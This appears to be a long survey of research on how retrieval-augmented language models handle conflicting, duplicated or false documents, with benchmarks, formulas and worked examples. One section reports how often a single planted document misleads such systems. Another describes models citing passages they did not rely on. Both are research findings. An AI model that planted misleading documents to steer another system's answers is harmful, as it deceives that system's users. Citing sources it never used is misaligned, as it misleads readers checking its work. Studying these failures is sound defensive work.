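With five cases of misinformation, CONFLICTS can show very little about false documents. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, put false documents in deliberately. Their benchmark, RAMDocs, has 500 questions about names that several people or things share. For each question they assembled:

- one to three correct answers, with one to three supporting documents for each
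- up to two false documents, made by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one
- up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents

One question is when Michael Jordan was born. Some documents give 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor with the same name, and a false one gives 1998. A correct response must include 1963 and 1956 and leave out 1998. A model that always reports every answer or always picks one will fail on this question.

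Wang and colleagues also proposed a system, MADAM-RAG, in which each document has its own agent (a separate call to the same model):

1. Each agent answers the question from its own document alone.
2. Another call to the model, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the aggregator's text and its own document again, and keeps or changes its answer.
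4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until no agent changes its answer, or for at most three rounds.

Each agent reads a single document, so the one document about the professor is still considered even when three others are about the basketball player. The aggregator then has to decide whether two different answers are about two people or one answer is false.

The table compares this with putting all the documents into one prompt. FaithEval tests only false documents and AmbigDocs only shared names.

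| Model (2024) and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, one prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

The gains were 15.8 to 19.2 points when false documents were the only problem, but only 1.8 to 5.8 points on RAMDocs, which is closer to what a real search returns. For Llama, 1.8 points is nine questions out of 500. The GPT-4o-mini runs probably used fewer questions, because one of that model's RAMDocs scores was 2.5%, which would be 12.5 correct answers out of 500.

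Adding false documents lowered every method's score. On 200 questions with two correct answers and one document for each answer, Llama's score with a single prompt fell by 46% as the number of false documents rose from none to three. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained the highest.

### Is the debate worth its cost?

In each round, MADAM-RAG calls the model once for each document's agent and once for the aggregator, so ten documents and three rounds can take 33 calls. Much of its benefit seems to come before any debate. On FaithEval, the first round produced about two-thirds of Llama's 15.8-point gain, and later rounds added the other 5.3 points.

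In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (November 2026), Lee, Eo and colleagues tested ways of checking documents with less computation. A model scored each document once for relevance, and the answering model received only the highest-scoring ones. The researchers compared this with scoring each document three times, adding judges for consistency and conflict, and voting over several answers. They used five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and the same documents throughout.

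A single relevance score did better than no checking on average across the five models, and none of the methods that used more compute was reliably better on CONFLICTS or RAMDocs. The benefit came mostly from choosing which documents the model read. On CONFLICTS, the gain for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 11.4 points when there was room for only three documents to 2.1 points when there was room for ten and nearly every document fitted.

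On RAMDocs the gains were small, such as 21.6% to 22.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. This makes sense because a false document that directly answers the question should score high for relevance. Lee and colleagues found that a correct document comes first in 476 of the 500 RAMDocs sets, so a model that favours the first document has an advantage. They did not run MADAM-RAG, and their results don't rule out that its debate helps with false documents.

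Other attempts to use MADAM-RAG have had mixed results. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), a version for conflicts between Chinese and English documents, beat single-prompt methods on text written from templates but did worse than them on more natural text. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, rebuilt the system with GPT-5-mini (2025) and tested it on ordinary factual questions. Even with no false documents, it answered only 56.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.0% for a single prompt, and gave no definite answer to 41.4%. The weaker performance may be partly because agents in Korn's version read each other's full responses, whereas agents in the original read the aggregator's text.

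Simply telling a model to delete conflicting passages doesn't work well, because it removes too much useful evidence. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) found this on RAMDocs with models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026). A method that first located each conflict kept more of it.

### Why copies are not extra evidence

The obvious rule when passages disagree is to follow the majority, but often there isn't one. In the 2024 study of Google results, at least half the results supported one answer in only 29% of the cases with a conflict. The workers in that study mostly chose the answer that appeared most often.

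Even a clear majority of passages can mislead if they share a source. Suppose two pages name Delft as Voss's university and three name Ghent. A majority vote picks Ghent, even if all three Ghent pages copied the same blog post and the two Delft pages had separate sources.

To see how much this matters, assume that Delft and Ghent were equally likely at the start, and that each independent source names the right one with probability *a*. With *m* independent sources for Delft and *n* for Ghent,

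$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Delft})}{\Pr(\text{Ghent})} = \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{m-n}$$

If *a* is 0.8, each independent source multiplies the odds by four. If the system counts every page as a source, *m* = 2 and *n* = 3, so the odds are four to one for Ghent, an 80% chance. If it recognises the copies and counts only independent sources, *n* falls to 1 and Delft has the 80% chance instead.

Reliability can change the result again. If the three pages had copied Ghent's own register of graduates, which is right 98% of the time, instead of a blog, that one source would favour Ghent by 49 to 1. The two Delft sources together favour Delft by 16 to 1, so Ghent would be about three times as likely, although it has fewer independent sources.

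### Which sources models follow

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the source of a claim affects which of two conflicting claims a model favours. They tested 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, using invented people, buildings and companies so that no model could already know the facts. They showed each model two tables that disagreed on one detail, each with an invented source. The models tended to favour government bodies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users.

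Repeating a table was enough to overturn this. The researchers set a government table against a claim from social media in three ways and measured how far the models' preference moved towards social media, on a scale where 100 would be a complete change in probability:

- Two copies of the table from two different users moved it by 33.9 points.
- Two copies from the same user moved it by 30.0 points.
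- One copy that named both users as its source moved it by 6.2 points.

The models responded mainly to how often the claim appeared and very little to how many people made it. Telling the models to ignore repetition and consider credibility helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

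The models in this study had to choose an answer immediately, without reasoning, so the effect may be smaller in systems that can compare sources first. A copy adds no information, but it can influence which of two competing claims a model chooses. Repetition seems to matter less when nothing contradicts the repeated text. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) gave models up to five copies or paraphrases of a single document, which hardly changed their accuracy.

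A system could remove duplicate pages before passing the rest to the model, but paraphrases are hard to detect, and two similar pages may be independent. It could also keep only trusted websites. In the 2024 study, this lowered GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 59.3 to 57.5 on questions with conflicts, and from 67.3 to 62.0 on all questions. Perhaps the filter also removed pages with the right answer, since obscure websites can be right. Trusted websites can also be out of date.

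Some methods try to judge each document by the model's own confidence. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built on invented company facts, with one correct document per question among outdated, false and irrelevant ones. The paper's method favours documents that seem to contain an answer and that lead the model to confident wording. It performed best in 28 of 30 settings across this and other benchmarks.

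A false document can still contain a clear answer. The false documents here also included hints of doubt, such as "pretty sure" and "last I heard", which real misinformation may lack. The model never received the documents' dates separately, so it had little to help it recognise an outdated figure unless the text mentioned a date.

### Documents planted to mislead

Someone who can add documents to a collection may plant one to make a system give a particular wrong answer. Korn measured how often a single planted document succeeded against systems built on GPT-5-mini, counting only questions that each system had answered correctly without it. It succeeded in 81.9% of cases when the system read ten passages in one prompt, 45.5% with MADAM-RAG, 43.8% when an agent could search again, and 24.4% when the system worked through about 2,600 passages piece by piece. The last system may have done best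 partly because the planted document was such a small part of what it read. Korn also cites a 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences. Planted texts still worked against more advanced systems in that benchmark, but Claude models resisted them markedly better than others. All of Korn's questions were single-hop. In a multi-hop search, a planted document might supply a false linking entity and affect later searches too.

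### Scoring how an answer treats conflicting evidence

Ordinary checks that an answer is supported can miss a conflict between documents, because they accept a claim if any document supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that also account for opposing documents. A language model splits the answer into short claims and compares each claim with every document separately, marking the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.

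For claim *i*, let *s* be the number of supporting documents and *c* the number of contradicting ones. For an answer with *n* claims,

$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\text{number of claims with } s_i > 0 \text{ and } c_i > 0}{n}$$

$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{s_i + c_i}$$

CS-C is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. CS-R is the average share of contradicting documents among those that take a side. Lower is better for both. Suppose an answer to the Larkfield question makes these three claims:

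| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Both sides? | Contradicting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voss was chief engineer until 1961 | 2 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Voss studied at Delft | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ilves studied at Leeds | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.50 |

Two of the three claims have documents on both sides, so CS-C is 0.67. CS-R is (0 + 0.25 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.25.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the one document that supports Leeds disappeared, the third claim would have only a contradicting document and would no longer count as a conflict. CS-C would then improve to 0.33, although the answer had become worse, and CS-R would rise to 0.42.

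An answer can lower both scores by acknowledging the disagreement. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so all four documents on Voss's education would support "Most sources name Delft, but one names Ghent", and the contradicting share would be zero.

To test the labelling, the researchers combined five earlier datasets into ConflictBench, which has 2,293 claims with their documents. In 93.5% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) correctly identified whether there was a conflict. In a sample of 50 errors, 28 were mistakes in the benchmark's labels, so the method's true accuracy may be slightly higher.

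They then had three models write reports on 100 subjects from documents that disagreed. They used three prompts: a plain request for a report, one with a brief request for caution and balance, and one with detailed rules about hedging, naming sources and pointing out conflicts. The table shows CS-C.

| Model | Plain prompt | Brief request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini (2026) | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
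| GPT-5.4 Nano (2026) | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

Asking for balance made very little difference, and the detailed rules made Qwen3-32B's score worse. CS-R followed the same pattern. For Qwen3-32B, it worsened from 0.171 with the plain prompt to 0.185 with the detailed rules.

This seems to conflict with Cattan and colleagues' finding that responses to questions of opinion improved greatly once the model had to name the type of conflict. But their judge read each response as a whole, while ConflictScore breaks it into claims. A report might state that one source recommends fasting for diabetics and another advises against it. A reader would call that balanced, but if the scoring splits it into two claims, a document contradicts each one. The ConflictScore researchers suspect this happened with the detailed rules. Their results therefore show only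 that prompts barely change this score, and prompts may still make reports more balanced.

The researchers also used ConflictScore to improve answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, by showing models the conflicts it had found and having them answer again. Accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. A prompt that asked for careful use of the evidence, without the score, produced nearly half of that gain.

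In one case, the second attempt was worse. The model had first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. After the feedback, it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing it was illegal too. ConflictScore weights all documents equally, so it can show that they disagree but not which to believe.

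## Disagreements lost between retrieval and answer

A model can weigh conflicting passages only if they are in its context together. A system that searches in rounds may retrieve one side of a disagreement in round one and the other in round three, summarise each separately, and then compare only summaries that omit the important details.

ReSP is especially prone to losing disagreements because its summariser receives the original question and the five new passages, but not the memory from earlier rounds. It therefore can't compare a new passage with an old entry that contradicts it. The judging step is the first to receive both entries, but it only checks whether the system can answer the question, and a memory with two answers in it may appear more than sufficient. Summarising is also less likely to preserve a pair of facts than a single one. If each side of a conflict survives with an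 independent probability of 0.8, both survive with a probability of only 0.64.

A system can lose one side without summarising at all. Many systems pool the results of several searches and keep only the passages with the highest scores. A common rule, reciprocal rank fusion, scores a passage by adding up

$$\frac{1}{c + r}$$

over every search that returned it, where *r* is its rank in that search and *c* is a constant. *DetouR* (2026) sets *c* to 59. A passage that comes fifth in three searches then scores 0.047, and one that comes first in a single search scores 0.017. In the Larkfield case, repeated searches about Mara Voss could keep returning passage A, while passage C turns up once and drops out.

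*DetouR* compared reciprocal rank fusion with a rule that takes results from each search in turn. In 18.6% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 13.9% of HotpotQA questions, reciprocal rank fusion lost a gold passage that the other rule kept. These figures measure the loss of useful passages, not of conflicts, but a passage that contradicts the system's current line of search may well be returned by few of its queries.

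### The Larkfield question with all four passages

Suppose the collection contains all four Larkfield passages. If a post can have only one holder at a time, two claims about who held it conflict when

$$v_1 \ne v_2 \quad \text{and} \quad T_1 \cap T_2 \ne \varnothing$$

where *v* is the person named and *T* the period the claim covers. The periods in A and C don't overlap, but if the summaries drop the dates, neither claim has any limits in time and the two seem to conflict.

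| What the memory keeps | How A and C look | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both engineers, with dates | Compatible | Delft for Voss, chief engineer until 1961, and Leeds for Ilves, chief engineer in 1963 |
| Both engineers, without dates | Contradictory | Delft, Leeds, both without an explanation, or none |
| Voss only | Nothing to compare | Delft, with no sign of doubt |

The first row has the best answer. The third row is the most worrying because its output looks exactly like that of a run in which the bridge had only one chief engineer. This might happen because the system stopped after passage B, because the summariser left out Ilves once Voss seemed to answer the question, or because the merging rule dropped passage C.

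Someone checking only the final memory couldn't detect the omission. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a judge that reads both the retrieved sources and the answer. The judge checks whether the sources conflict and whether the answer treated them correctly, and it doesn't count compatible details as a conflict. Such a judge could detect that passage C was missing from the answer if the system had retrieved it.

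### Two well-supported branches

When sources disagree about a linking entity, the chain splits. For example, passages A and B might lead to Delft, while C and D lead to Leeds. Each branch has a source for every hop, so checking either one alone would find nothing wrong.

A system that votes over final answers would count ten more pages about Voss's education in favour of Delft, even though they don't help establish who was chief engineer. If each of *k* hops has two candidates, there can be up to 2 to the power *k* branches, but the split is harmless if they all end at the same answer.

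The *North Star* question, where sources name different publishers, is a real example. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives another, which asks for the capital of the country with Europe's highest mountain. Some sources say the mountain is Elbrus, so the answer is Moscow, and others say it is Mont Blanc, so the answer is Paris or Rome. The *MARCH* benchmark has 2,209 multi-hop questions, each with two readings and two accepted answers. Many of these questions have two readings because of ambiguous names or wording rather than conflicting sources, but the effect on the search is the same.

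ReAct, a widely used design in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching, gave only 21.0% to 23.2% of the accepted answers, depending on the model. Park and colleagues attribute this to ReAct committing early to one reading, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a system that always followed one reading correctly would score 50%. With Qwen3-235B (2025), ReAct did no better than the same model without retrieval.

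Their own system, CLARION, lists the possible readings before it searches, then collects evidence for each. It scored 38.7% with Qwen3-235B, 29.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31.5% with DeepSeek-V3.1 (all 2025). Two people with web access scored 73.0% on a sample of 60 questions. Some of CLARION's gain may come from its instruction to cover every reading in the answer. Listing readings in advance also works better for an ambiguous word than for a disagreement that emerges during retrieval, such as a second chief engineer named only in passage C.

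*Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes a system that searches separately for evidence on each hypothesis, then has a model check whether the evidence from these branches conflicts. If it can't decide between the hypotheses, the system writes new ones and searches again. This is better than counting votes, but the model compares summaries of the branches, so it still can't use a date that a summary left out.

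### Where 73 planted conflicts went

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) traced conflicts from the source documents to the final report. The researchers used 11 tasks from a benchmark of legal work, in which agents review a company's documents and write a report on possible problems. They planted 73 conflicts by changing a number in some documents but not others. The agents received only the ordinary instructions.

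GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 (all 2026) did each task twice under three policies:

- **None:** a single agent read the documents and wrote the report.
- **Optional:** a lead agent could read documents itself and could also assign work to other agents.
- **Required:** workers read separate sets of documents, and the lead wrote the report without access to the sources.

All three policies had the same spending allowance. The main measure, pair recall, is the share of conflicts for which both numbers are present at a given stage:

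$$R_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\{A_i, B_i\} \subseteq E_{i,t}\big]$$

*A* and *B* are the two versions of number *i*, and *E* is the evidence about that number at stage *t*. The bracket equals 1 if *E* contains both versions and 0 otherwise. If workers read both versions of seven numbers out of ten but report both for only three, pair recall falls from 70% to 30%.

The table combines results from the three models. For the last column, a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the report identified the discrepancy and described it accurately.

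| Policy | Both numbers read | Both reported by workers | Both available to the lead | Both in the report | Conflict detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | no workers | 50.2% | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| Optional | 62.8% | 12.8% | 54.8% | 25.8% | 24.2% |
| Required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 15.8% | 13.2% |

The agents read both numbers in more of the conflicts under mandatory delegation than with a single agent (68.7% against 50.2%), yet detection fell from 16.2% to 13.2%. The workers had read both numbers in 301 cases, but their reports included both in only 106 of these (35.2%). The reports included both numbers 49.5% of the time when a single worker had read both, but only 26.8% of the time when different workers had read them. A worker that sees only one number cannot detect that another document contradicts it.

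The loss between workers and lead is large in all three models. The fall in detection is much less certain, because detections fell only from 71 to 58 out of 438, all from the same 11 tasks. Haiku 5.5 detected slightly more conflicts under mandatory delegation (17.8% against 15.8%), and Zhang and colleagues found three cases in which the judge had given credit for the wrong comparison. Most of the increase in reading came from Haiku, whose pair recall at that stage rose from 21.2% to 65.8%, while the two GPT models gained 8.9 and 2.1 points.

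Even when the lead had both numbers, it often failed to flag the conflict between them. It flagged 52 of 72 conflicts when one worker reported both numbers, but only 6 of 35 when the numbers came from different workers. The first figure probably overstates the lead's ability to detect conflicts, because a worker that reports both numbers may already have noticed the conflict. Single agents didn't depend on other agents' reports, but they detected fewer than a third of the conflicts for which they had read both numbers.

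Optional delegation had the highest detection rate, but the workers may not be the reason. With each GPT model, workers reported both numbers for just one of 146 conflicts, yet detection was still higher than for a single agent. Requiring delegation also split up the documents and kept the lead away from the sources, so the study can't show which of these three changes caused the loss.

### Does the same thing happen in multi-hop search?

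Much like ReSP's summariser, a worker in this study writes notes on its own documents without seeing what the others contain, and the final step works from those notes.

One advantage of searching in rounds is that the system already has an entry about Voss when passage C arrives. If the summariser were given that entry, it could compare the two names and go back to passage A. The question also helps. The review agents couldn't predict which of many numbers would matter, but a question about a chief engineer gives the system good reason to record every name it finds for that post, though less reason to record the dates.

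The search loop also has a disadvantage, because it chooses what to read and may never retrieve documents supporting the other side once it has settled on Voss, whereas the workers had the documents divided among them. The loss in multi-hop question answering could therefore be smaller or larger than 35.2%.

Pair recall itself would be easy to apply here. Researchers could plant a second linking entity in a collection and check whether both names appear in the retrieved passages, the summaries and the final prompt. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) already labels steps whose partial answer contradicts the previous one. These labels would catch a switch from Voss to Ilves, but not a second name the system never wrote down.

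### When both sides reach the model

A system needs to keep both sides of a disagreement, but it can still answer wrongly when it does. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models text passages and database facts, and planted false information in one or the other. The prompt warned that the evidence might conflict. On the multi-hop questions, the exact-match score of GPT-5.1 (2025) fell from 58.1% to 33.7% when the researchers added false database facts, and from 82.8% to 55.6% when they added false passages.

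Exact match makes these drops look worse than they are. One question asks where the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. The correct answer is New York City, but a false passage says Los Angeles. GPT-4o (2024) gave both, which exact match counts as a failure, even though its evidence included no dates or reliable sources to show which was correct.

Zhao and colleagues then had the models list every candidate answer with a short explanation before choosing one. This keeps the alternatives visible, but the model still has to choose between them. On the multi-hop questions, listing the candidates raised GPT-4o's exact match from 33.7% to 42.8% with false database facts, and from 44.4% to 46.5% with false passages. But Qwen3-8B (2025) dropped from 47.0% to 23.7% with false passages.

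### Looking for conflicts before answering

Another repair is to have a separate model look for conflicts first. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) presents CARE-RAG, which calls its method conflict-driven summarisation:

1. The model writes several answers from memory.
2. It condenses the retrieved passages into a list of relevant facts.
3. A small model compares the answers from memory with this list and reports any conflict, with a reason.
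4. The main model answers from all of this material.

The conflict check therefore comes after the summary, and it compares the retrieved text with the model's memory, not the passages with one another. If step 2 leaves out Ilves, he can reappear in step 3 only if he is in the model's memory.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CARE-RAG reached 55.9% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 35.3% for ordinary retrieval. Most of that gain probably comes from steps other than the conflict check. Removing the check lowered scores by 0.6 to 3.7 points across two models and the three benchmarks where this was tested, including drops of 0.8 and 3.0 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. The main results don't include a false-alarm rate for the check. CARE-RAG searches only once, so these tests don't cover conflicts between retrieval rounds.

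*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier to compare every pair among five retrieved passages, and sends uncertain pairs to GPT-4o-mini (2024). It then favours credible sources when facts conflict and recent sources when information is outdated, and presents all sides when opinions differ. On AmbigQA, a benchmark of ambiguous questions, it answered 65.8% correctly, compared with 60.5% for a single prompt that asked the model to find and resolve conflicts.

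On 500 questions, most of them with planted conflicts, the detector missed about 14% of the conflicts (recall 85.6%), and about 8% of its alarms were false (precision 92.1%). Together with its overall accuracy of 90.8%, these figures imply a false alarm on about 5.4% of the pairs that did not conflict.

That rate becomes a problem over several rounds. Five passages make 10 pairs, but three rounds of five make

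$$\frac{15 \times 14}{2} = 105$$

pairs. Only 30 of these lie within a single round. A detector that runs separately in each round would miss the other 75, including A and C if they arrived in different rounds. Checking all 105 would produce five or six false alarms on average if none of the passages conflicted and the rate stayed the same. In practice, many pairs would concern different subjects and be easier to dismiss, so this may be too pessimistic.

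Comparing only claims about the same subject and relation would require fewer checks, but it would miss conflicts that take several steps to infer. In one example from *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025), one text places the town of Novo Jardim in the state of Tocantins, while the other says that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. GPT-4o-mini reported a conflict in 83.6% of the paper's 1,080 cases but located every contradiction in only 55.0%. Every case contained a conflict, so a model that always reported one would have scored 100% on detection.

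### Memories that keep both claims

A system could also store the claims in a form that makes them easy to compare. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes two common faults in memories that several agents share. The memory can hold contradictory entries with nothing to show which is current, and entries can lose their source and date.

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a memory that never overwrites a claim. The memory stores each claim with its subject, relation, value, timestamp and evidence, and reports a conflict if a relation that should have one value has two. On 282 questions with conflicting facts, it showed the conflict every time, while a memory that kept only the latest value never did. Both had the same accuracy, 97.5%, because the latest fact was usually the right one.

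When StateFuse abstained on close conflicts, accuracy fell to 64.9%, while the share of wrong answers fell only from 2.5% to 2.1%. It gave up about 92 right answers to avoid one wrong one. Abstaining made more sense in a separate set of 50 artificial tasks, where the agent could check a fact before acting. The cautious memories that kept conflicts succeeded on every task, and the one that overwrote them succeeded on 60%. A search system can make such a check by running another search. A plain list of all the values did as well as StateFuse in both tests, so the benefit came from keeping the values rather than from the more elaborate design.

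For the Larkfield question, StateFuse would report Voss and Ilves as a conflict if its rules allowed only one chief engineer per bridge, and would report nothing if they allowed several. Neither result is quite right, because the timestamp records when the claim was made, not when the person held the post.

The system in *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) does store a time period for each fact. Fixed rules decide which value is current, and a value from a less trusted source can't replace one from a more trusted source. The researchers tested it with GPT-4.1-mini (2025) on artificial histories of coding work. When a document or the assistant's own guess contradicted the user, LEDGER answered 62 of 67 questions correctly, compared with 31 for a model that reread the whole history. But the researchers had built the same order of trust into the test. On a benchmark of long chats, a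 version that could also search the original text scored 74.8%, matching the score with the full history while using about 1% as much text.

LEDGER doesn't read dates in the text. It starts each fact's period when a source states the fact, and a later claim from an equally trusted source replaces the earlier one. If the system read passage A before passage C, the current chief engineer would be Ilves and the answer would be "Leeds", but the opposite order would give "Delft". LEDGER also hides less trusted sources' values from the answering model, so a disagreement can stay recorded without affecting the answer.

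*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns against always preferring the newest claim, because two claims may both be true in different contexts. The memory in *MoM* (2026) uses one kind of link when a value replaces another and a different kind when values compete. It also keeps the evidence for every value, including outdated ones. Voss and Ilves could then appear as successive chief engineers, each with a supporting passage, as long as the model that wrote the entries had kept "until 1961".

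## Checking whether evidence and citations support an answer

Someone who receives the answer "Delft" will rarely read the whole trajectory behind it. With citations, they can check just the cited passages. But models often cite passages that don't establish the claim, so researchers test the citations as well as the answers.

### The standard check

The usual check goes claim by claim:

1. Split the answer into claims and set aside any that need no citation.
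2. Collect the passages that the answer cites for each claim.
3. Ask a person or, more cheaply but less reliably, an LLM judge whether those passages establish the claim.

Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited passages support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claim. The table gives a worked example using an answer to the Larkfield question with four claims and five citations.

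| Claim | Cited passages | Supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara Voss was chief engineer until 1961 | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Voss studied at Delft | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| A chief engineer of the bridge studied at Delft | A and B | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| The bridge opened in 1963 | B | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/4 (75%) and precision is 4/5 (80%). The last claim is true, and passage C would support it, but the answer cites the wrong passage.

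Both scores give every claim the same weight. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has two citations for the word "novel" and three for the title, but none for "three months", the only fact the user wanted. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, partly avoids this problem by checking only claims that could affect the verdict on a report.

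### When no single passage is enough

The third claim in the table is the typical multi-hop case, in which neither passage is enough alone. The judge has to read the two passages together. Otherwise it would reject the claim, and recall would fall to 50%.

Even when a judge is given all the cited text together, its prompt can lead it to underrate a conclusion drawn from several passages. The judge's prompt in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) combines all the cited text, but reserves "fully supported" for statements that are almost identical to part of it, and a conclusion drawn from two passages rarely is.

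Precision has a similar problem. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for questions about images, uses a support score *s* of 1, 0.5 or 0 and defines the two measures as

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s(a_i, C_i)$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|C_i|} \sum_{j} s(a_i, c_{i,j})$$

where *a* is a sentence of the answer, *C* the set of documents it cites and *c* a single document from that set. Recall uses the whole set, but precision scores each document alone. If passages A and B each get 0.5 for the third Larkfield claim, precision falls to (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 62.5%, although neither citation is superfluous. A fairer test would remove one citation at a time and see whether the claim still has enough support.

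*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, reports that the claims its judge rated unsupported typically combined several passages and were not invented. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from a test that found no made-up document identifiers, and a real document can still fail to support the claim that cites it.

Checking passages together is harder when the evidence is long. *PANINI-DR* (2026) describes an audit that deletes every unsupported claim from an answer, rebuilds the answer from the rest and grades it again. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra (2026), processes the evidence in windows of 80,000 characters. If passages A and B fell in different windows, it might never process them together.

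### Checking against a summary

When a system discards its retrieved passages, the checker can compare the answer only with the working summary. If the summariser wrote "Ghent" where passage B has "Delft", the answer "Ghent" would match the summary and the checker would miss the error.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found real cases of this kind in open-source deep-research systems. In one, the component that summarises search results invented a claim, and the later components passed it on faithfully. Checking the final step's output against its input would not have caught the error.

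Summaries of one document had far fewer mistakes than summaries of several. In MS-Agent, where GPT-5 nano (2025) summarises one document at a time, 0.9% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake. In AI-Q, an Nvidia system that summarises all the results of a query together, 62.0% did. Missing citations count as mistakes here, and the two systems use different models, so the number of documents doesn't explain the whole gap.

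Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's report writer original snippets in place of its researchers' notes. Across 50 questions, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each recall figure has a standard error of about four points, so the gain in recall could be partly chance.

### Correct, supported and used

An answer can be correct without support, and a passage can support an answer that the model took from memory. To address the second case, Wallat and colleagues introduced a distinction between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also among those retrieved and causally influenced the statement. They use the term post-rationalisation for when a model produces an answer first and then looks for a passage to cite.

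| What the model did | Correct answer? | Cited text supports it? | Model used the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read passage B, answered "Delft" and cited B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembered "Delft", then found passage B to cite | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remembered "Delft" and cited a page about its canals | Yes | No | No |
| Answered "Ghent" from a page with the wrong university and cited it | No | Yes | Yes |

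The difference between the first two rows matters when the evidence changes, though a reader who only wants to verify "Delft" may not care about it. If somebody corrects passage B, a model that relied on the passage should change its answer, while one that relied on memory may repeat the old one.

Many claims that lack support in an agent's sources can still be true. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) checked claims by financial agents first against the sources in the run and then against outside sources. Depending on the agent, the second check confirmed between 43% and 91% of the claims that had failed the first, so the rate of unsupported claims does not measure how many claims are false.

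### Planting words to see whether a citation moves

Nobody can observe directly which passage a model relied on, so Wallat and colleagues devised an indirect test. The model answers a question with citations. The researchers then copy a few words from one of its claims into a passage it didn't cite for that claim, and ask the question again. The original source is still among the passages, so a model that cites what it used should not switch its citation to the altered passage.

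In a test on questions from real users, Command R+, a Cohere model from 2024, cited an altered document in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited. The rate was 55% when the model had already cited the document for something else, and 12% when the document was random.

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the control that this test had lacked. They measured how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words, and subtracted:

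$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

The control makes a big difference for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. Counting any citation of the altered passage gives a raw rate of 79% to 90%, which looks poor without the control. The rate without the planted words was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer cited. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from a similar set-up, so it may be too high.

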